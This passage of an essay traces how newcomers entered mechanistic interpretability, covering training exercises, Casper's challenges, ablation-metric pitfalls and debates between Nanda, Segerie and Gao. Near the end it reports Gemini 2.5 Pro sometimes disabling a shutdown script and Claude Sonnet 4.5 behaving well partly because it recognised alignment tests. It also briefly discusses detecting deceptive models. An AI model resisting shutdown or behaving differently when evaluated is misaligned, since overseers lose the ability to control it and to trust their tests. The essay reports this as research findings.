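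The separation meant that newcomers could miss earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that reading lists in popular introductions to the field often began in 2021 or 2022. In his guide, Nanda credited activation patching to the 2022 paper on ROME, the method for editing facts that one of Apart's hackathon teams tested, although two groups had already used the technique on neural networks in 2020. He also considered activation patching mechanistic, but not ROME, which relies on it.

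Linear probes are a better example of what newcomers could miss. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probes appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's representations. Suppose a probe identifies a word's grammatical role 85% of the time from the model's representations, and 86% of the time when given random vectors instead, one for each word. The probe has probably just learned which words are usually nouns. Someone who starts with a recent tutorial may not know to test the probe on random vectors.

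When the newer community began submitting papers to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained publicly that it was reinventing their tools. Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, criticised a paper for ignoring about five years of relevant work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the newer community's reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms led to a deeper understanding of how models behave. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the academic community, partly agree. They say the work on induction heads went further than earlier studies, which described heads one at a time, because it explained how pairs of heads interact. They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

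That popularity brought money and students, and many NLP researchers started to call their own work mechanistic. *Unboxing the Black Box* says instead that academics have not widely adopted the term. If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right, some of the apparent growth in mechanistic interpretability came from established researchers who relabeled their work, and a count of people who use the term would overstate the number of newcomers.

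The two communities have since moved closer together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition at the academics' own workshop, intended to speed up progress in mechanistic interpretability. One of its two tracks was about finding circuits. The paper mentions several existing methods, including one by Nanda and another by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita, who came from NLP. Ferrando also worked with Nanda through MATS, on the paper about how models recognise names.

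Fazl Barez, who helped Quirke and several of Apart's hackathon winners turn their ideas into papers, has written with people from both communities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Saphra, reviews what interpretability can contribute to AI safety.

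## Did the shared exercises narrow what newcomers studied?

In 2023 a large share of newcomers to AI safety chose interpretability, and many of their first projects resembled the exercises. It is harder to tell whether the exercises caused this.

The argument that they did is that the exercises made some questions easier to study than others. TransformerLens made small GPT-style models easy to inspect, and the exercises supplied most of the other things a project needs: prompts, a measure of success, working code and published results for comparison. Newcomers usually have a few weeks, little computing power and a need to show a mentor or funder something finished, so they pick questions they can answer quickly on small models. Their results become new notebooks and open problems about the same models, which make similar questions even easier for the next group. Nobody has to ask at any point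 how much an answer would help make AI safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student has ten working days. A project extending the name circuit takes one day to set up, which leaves nine for experiments. A project on why a large chat model flatters its users takes seven days to set up, which leaves three, because she has to write the prompts, find a way to measure flattery and rent a bigger computer. She will probably finish the first project and not the second, even if she thinks the second matters more.

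Nanda's December 2022 guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, also pointed readers to McDougall's tutorials and GPT-2 Small.

However, the student would have been short of time and computing power even without the notebooks. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-2 Small for the name task before any exercise covered it. If tidy tasks on small models are the natural place to start, the exercises may have reflected newcomers' choices as much as shaped them.

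### Sorting 19 projects by model and task

As a rough test, the table sorts what newcomers studied in 12 entries to Apart's hackathons from 2022 and 2023 and in seven MATS projects from 2023 to 2025.

The hackathon entries are those by Foote, Quirke and poppingtonic; those by the teams led by Hoelscher-Obermaier, Sato, Mitelut, ojorgensen and Mikhail L; the Connect Four network; Mathwin and Corlouer's circuit for "he" and "she"; Miller and Neo's neuron for "an"; and two challenges described below. The MATS projects are the papers on copy suppression, transcoders, recognising names and refusing requests, plus three that Google DeepMind described when it explained its change of approach.

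| What the project studied | Hackathon entries (of 12) | MATS projects (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A toy network trained for one task | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-2 or language models of similar size | 6 | 2 |
| Larger language models | 1 | 5 |
| A narrow task with a definite right answer | 10 | 0 |

(The first three rows divide the projects by model, and the last counts them again by task.)

The hackathon entries fit the narrowing argument well, but the MATS projects hardly do. However, this is a convenience sample, and the two groups differ in almost every way. MATS scholars had months to work, a mentor, and had passed a competitive selection process. Most also worked later, when better open models were available. Google DeepMind chose its three examples to illustrate the kind of research it now favours, so the sample probably overstates how far scholars moved away from the exercises.

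Seven of the 12 hackathon entries are from November 2022, when ARENA was just starting and Nanda hadn't published his list. Five of those seven already studied a narrow task with a right answer. Apart's starter notebooks and Nanda's opening talk may have influenced those teams, but most of the shared material came too late to do so.

Experienced researchers also kept returning to the same tasks. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes two tasks because researchers had studied them extensively (indirect object identification and arithmetic) and two because they hadn't (multiple-choice questions and a set of school science questions). It warns that a field that keeps using the same tasks may get better only at those tasks.

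The evidence supports only the fairly weak claim that beginners started with topics that already had tools and examples, and that many of those who continued moved to other topics. Nobody knows what the people who stopped after one small project would have studied without the shared exercises.

### Casper's secret rule

Stephen Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, criticised "streetlight" interpretability, in which researchers picked models and tasks that suited their methods, as someone might look for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. He thought this was why the field had no big wins and few tools that engineers would use on a real problem.

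In February 2023 Casper made up two rules for sorting inputs into two classes, trained a small network on each, and challenged people to recover the rules from the networks, so solvers couldn't choose a convenient task. Stefan Heimersheim (StefanHex, who wrote the 50-line tutorial) and Hobbhahn took on both challenges at an Apart hackathon and described the work in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023). Each challenge took them about 24 working hours, followed by a few more days of testing and writing.

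One network classified pictures of handwritten digits. Casper gave a picture of a "1" as a hint. The last layer before the output had 200 neurons, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted its activations along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the arms.

They then generated, for each neuron, a picture that would activate it strongly. Many of these looked like a "1", and many others looked like the negative of one. When they added the hint to the plot, it landed at the far end of one arm. The negative of the hint lined up with the other arm. This suggested scoring each picture by its similarity to the hint:

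score = sum over all pixels of *x* × (*c* − 0.5)

where *x* is the brightness of a pixel in the picture and *c* is the brightness of the same pixel in the hint. Pictures with a high or low score belong to class 1, and those in between to class 0. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures.

Casper had actually used a distance, adding up |*x* − *c*| over all the pixels. Small and large distances meant class 1, and middling ones class 0. The two rules are nearly the same. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, and *c* is exactly 0 or 1, then

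|*x* − *c*| = *c* − 2*x*(*c* − 0.5)

so the total distance is a constant minus twice the score. A middling distance therefore means a middling score. (The match isn't exact in practice, because some pixels in the hint are grey.)

To test whether the network worked this way, the pair sorted its neurons into 48 that detect a "1", 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing. Then they set the detectors to zero, as a learner would in ARENA's induction exercise, but the network put nearly every picture in class 1. The neurons that detect the negative have a resting value below zero, so setting them to zero partly switched them on.

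Using each neuron's lowest value in the dataset fixed the problem. Removing the detectors for the negative now reduced performance to chance on pictures that resembled the negative, but made little difference on pictures that resembled the hint. The researchers also swapped activations between pictures that their explanation treated as equivalent, and the network gave the same label 93–94% of the time.

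Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, though he regretted the hint. It had let one other person find the rule by experimenting with the network, without looking inside it.

### When there is no algorithm to find

Casper's other network was a one-layer transformer that read two whole numbers, each from 0 to 112, and output 0 or 1. The rule behind it was a short program with squares, square roots and a remainder.

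Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tried attention patterns, patching and ablating neurons before they found an approach that worked. Attention turned out to matter little. Fixing every attention pattern at its average left about 93% of the model's answers unchanged. For that simplified model, they could describe the decision as two tests that a pair of numbers *x* and *y* must both pass:

*a*(*x*) + *b*(*y*) > *s*  and  *c*(*x*) + *d*(*y*) > *t*

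Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are lists the model learned, with one entry for each possible number, and *s* and *t* are thresholds. The model had memorised the rough shape of the region where the answer is 1. It did not compute squares or square roots, and the pair argued that nobody could recover Casper's program from it.

Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". He thought the result counted against the hope that networks contain neat programs that people could decompile. If networks mostly fill in the gaps between their training examples, he expected very limited progress on larger models and tasks that nobody had hand-picked.

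This is a good warning for someone fresh from the exercises, nearly all of which lead to an algorithm. A learner who has seen induction heads, the name circuit and modular addition could easily conclude that every behaviour has one. But Casper's challenge is also evidence in favour of the exercises. Two people with the usual tools worked out most of what an unfamiliar network was doing, on a task chosen by a critic. They described themselves as somewhat experienced, though, and several others who tried got stuck.

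One reader defended toy problems because more people can work on them, each attempt takes few resources, and they isolate one difficulty at a time. The reader added that researchers can always drop the methods that fail on bigger models. Casper replied that the field's reliance on toy problems had helped make it unproductive, though his own two challenges were, as he admitted, completely toy. Both views could be right, since testing a method on a toy problem is only useful if people go on to test it on bigger models.

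### Too many newcomers?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie objected to the whole field, not just its choice of tasks. Nanda had listed 20 ways in which interpretability might reduce the risks from AI, and Segerie disagreed with most of them.

Much of Segerie's case concerned deception. Nanda had suggested that researchers might catch a deceptive model by identifying circuits or features in parts of it. Segerie couldn't see how explaining the name circuit brought anyone closer to that. The circuit explains why GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" over "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. He also didn't think a list of every feature would settle whether a model was dangerous, because a feature that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise one. A model might also have no deceptive thoughts to find until it had an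 opportunity to deceive.

He thought other methods would usually make discoveries first. For instance, researchers measuring models' loss noticed that models suddenly learn to copy repeated text, and later found the induction heads responsible. If future models have to reason in written English to carry out a complicated plan, reading that reasoning should be easier than decoding activations.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed in a comment under Segerie's post. He thought this was the wrong way to judge new science, because a big breakthrough opens up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. His argument is a reasonable defence of having a field of interpretability, but a weaker defence of sending most newcomers into it.

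According to Segerie, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA in June 2023 were about interpretability, Apart's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other events, and the interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get into. Segerie worried that people applied for those places, were rejected and became discouraged, when they could have been useful elsewhere.

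If ARENA participants had chosen projects in proportion to the time spent on each subject after the basics, about seven of the 16 would have been on interpretability, but twice as many were. Some participants had probably come to ARENA to work on interpretability. Interpretability projects also need less computing power than training agents or large models, which matters when participants have only a week or so to finish.

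LessWrong's page of posts from Apart's hackathons has a similar pattern for the same period. Eight of the nine posts up to July 2023 are about interpretability, one of them only partly. Of the four from 2024, only the one on computational mechanics comes close. But Apart set the topics of its events, so the pattern may reflect the organisers' choices more than the participants' interests.

O'Rourke and McDougall had much the same concern about ARENA in 2023, and the course has since added other subjects. Segerie later became more hopeful about interpretability and welcomed the wider range of topics at ARENA and MATS.

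### One circuit, many scores

The published name circuit reproduces 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that this number depends heavily on how the researcher ablates (removes) the rest of the model. This matters for beginners because ablation is one of the first techniques they learn, and its code is so short that the choices in it are easy to miss.

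Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, at the token positions where the circuit didn't need it. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Replacing only the connections that the circuit leaves out, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially.
- Using activations from a single other sentence, instead of an average over many, tended to lower it.
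- Making the replacement at every token position lowered it as well.

The circuit is meant to be a set of connections at particular positions, so the most direct test replaces only the connections outside it, treating each position separately. The median score on that test was well over 100%, where 100% would be an exact match with the whole model. The circuit alone therefore favors the right name more strongly than the whole model does, so something outside the circuit must be weakening that preference.

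Even the arithmetic makes a difference. Take two invented sentences on which the full model's logit differences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, which gives

(3 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 100%

Dividing first and then averaging gives

(3/4 + 2/1) / 2 = 137.5%

The second method also gave much higher scores on real sentences. When the full model gives the two names nearly equal probability, the division can produce a score in the tens of thousands of percent. The average is good, but scores vary a lot between sentences, and for many of them the circuit matches the model poorly.

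Some of these choices change the question as well as the score. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences keeps whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The researcher is then studying how the model picks the right name, given that it will produce one. Setting activations to zero removes that shared information too, so the circuit also has to include the parts that make the model predict a name at all.

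Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. Swapping in the value from another input changes nothing, but setting the value to zero breaks the model. Whether the connection counts as part of the circuit therefore depends on which type of ablation is used.

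Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model, and all three had seemed to miss part of the answer. The answer key was based on ablating by setting values to zero, while the methods swapped in values from other inputs or approximated doing so. Miller and colleagues corrected the key and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, as the third already did. All three then found the whole circuit.

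Learners can still use ablation, but a sentence such as "this head is responsible for half the effect" is incomplete unless it also says what replaced the head's output, at which positions, and how the effect was averaged. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that each had made a different combination of choices. So many people had studied the same circuit in the same small model that it was easier to discover that the scores were unreliable, though *MIB* raises this repetition as a concern.

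### What carries over from GPT-2 Small

Nanda has always argued for starting small partly because it is faster. His updated guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), describes the field as one that people can learn alone, with modest computing power and short feedback loops. An experiment on GPT-2 Small takes seconds or minutes, so a beginner can make many mistakes in a day and learn from them. They would learn much more slowly on a model where the same experiment took an hour.

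Speed is useful only if the lessons apply elsewhere. Google DeepMind argues that they do, and gives an example that didn't involve activations. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro received notice that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which of two instructions took priority. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

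Nanda's team compares this kind of careful prompt edit to designing a patching experiment. In both, the researcher changes one thing, keeps the rest the same and tries to rule out other explanations. The habit seems to carry over, although people could also learn it in many other fields.

Former exercise-takers have also moved on to very different problems. In one MATS project that Google DeepMind describes, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model before and after it was trained to reason at length. The biggest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. The earlier model continued fairly well when given the word "Wait", but it didn't go back at the right points on its own. They then let the earlier model write and used the reasoning model to choose when it should go back, which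 recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

In another project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang looked for a way to stop a model from learning an unwanted pattern that appeared in all of its training examples. After several failures, they removed the directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. This prevented some cases of emergent misalignment. Neither project resembles the name circuit, though both depend on changing a model's internal values.

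These examples show that some newcomers moved on to other topics after the exercises. The exercises may still have delayed them, since a scholar who spent six months on GPT-2 Small before moving to reasoning models might have learned just as much in one month.

### Nanda's change of mind

The newcomers' choice of problems became part of a larger dispute in 2025. Many people had entered the field hoping to understand neural networks completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

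Nanda had stopped expecting this. Wiblin (2025), introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda recorded that July, summarised his new view that recognising 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should still help if people combine it with other safeguards. Nanda said in the interview that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

His team at Google DeepMind gave several reasons for giving up the larger aim. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations with only a few features active. The team could lower the error but didn't know what a given amount of it meant. It learned more from practical tests. One mostly contradicted the team's prediction that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an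 ordinary probe. The team also said that self-repair, which learners meet when they remove the name movers, was an obstacle to clean experiments.

The team's main example of what to do instead was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The technique is similar to the exercise of steering GPT-2 towards happier text.

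The team doesn't consider toy models or GPT-2 Small good places for open-ended exploration, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't exist in the most advanced systems. It accepts that a great project might still use one, but expects a clearer link to safety and a convincing practical test. The person who did most to make GPT-2 Small easy to study had therefore come to share much of the critics' view of it as a research subject.

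### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) replied that people had been too quick to declare the larger project dead. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He compared practical methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expected full understanding to stay useful for longer, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

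Gao's evidence came partly from the circuit that ARENA's learners reproduce. It has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. His team had since trained models in which most connections are zero. The team could explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity in these models with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person could often understand the result in a day. The circuits also passed a harder test, in which the team replaced everything outside them with averages over ordinary training text instead of averages over sentences from the same task.

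Gao acknowledged that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team built new models to be easy to understand, while Wang and colleagues explained an existing one. He hoped that a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build or understand the next one. If he is right, small models are still worth studying for their own sake.

One reader objected that nobody could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that explaining only the relevant part is hard because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer. Gao admitted that the goal might be impossible but thought the possible benefit justified the attempt.

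Others criticised the practical approach because it might crowd out other research. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their work would be useful, let alone within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability takes more resources than prompting a model, so if researchers judge both by the same practical score, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. Google DeepMind had partly anticipated this objection by allowing practical tests of understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

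### Which of these arguments concern beginners?

Most of this dispute, including Segerie's doubts about deception and Gao's hopes for an interpretable GPT-1, is about how experienced researchers and their employers should spend years of work. A student who spends a week on induction heads isn't committing to complete reverse-engineering, and Nanda still thinks GPT-2 Small is good enough for practice. Segerie's figures on newcomers matter more to course organizers, who decide which subjects students try before choosing one.

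Some of the field's unsolved problems also affect the exercises. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's unsolved problems at length in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which has the same title as the online copy of Nanda's list. Its authors include Nanda and Casper, as well as Bloom, Conmy, Heimersheim and Miller, who had all taken part in MATS or Apart's hackathons.

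Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. ARENA's circuit exercises give learners plenty of practice at the last two, but the exercises have already split the network into attention heads and MLP layers. These units are convenient because the programmer defined them and the library has a hook for each. They may be the wrong units, though, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things and one function can be spread across several heads. Nobody has found a split that clearly works better for every model, so a course can't just teach a better one.

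The problem with ablation is much easier to fix. A learner who has just zeroed L5H5 can change one line of the hook to replace the head's output with its average, and another to use activations from a different sentence. If the three results differ, working out why would take an afternoon, and no solution notebook would give the answer.
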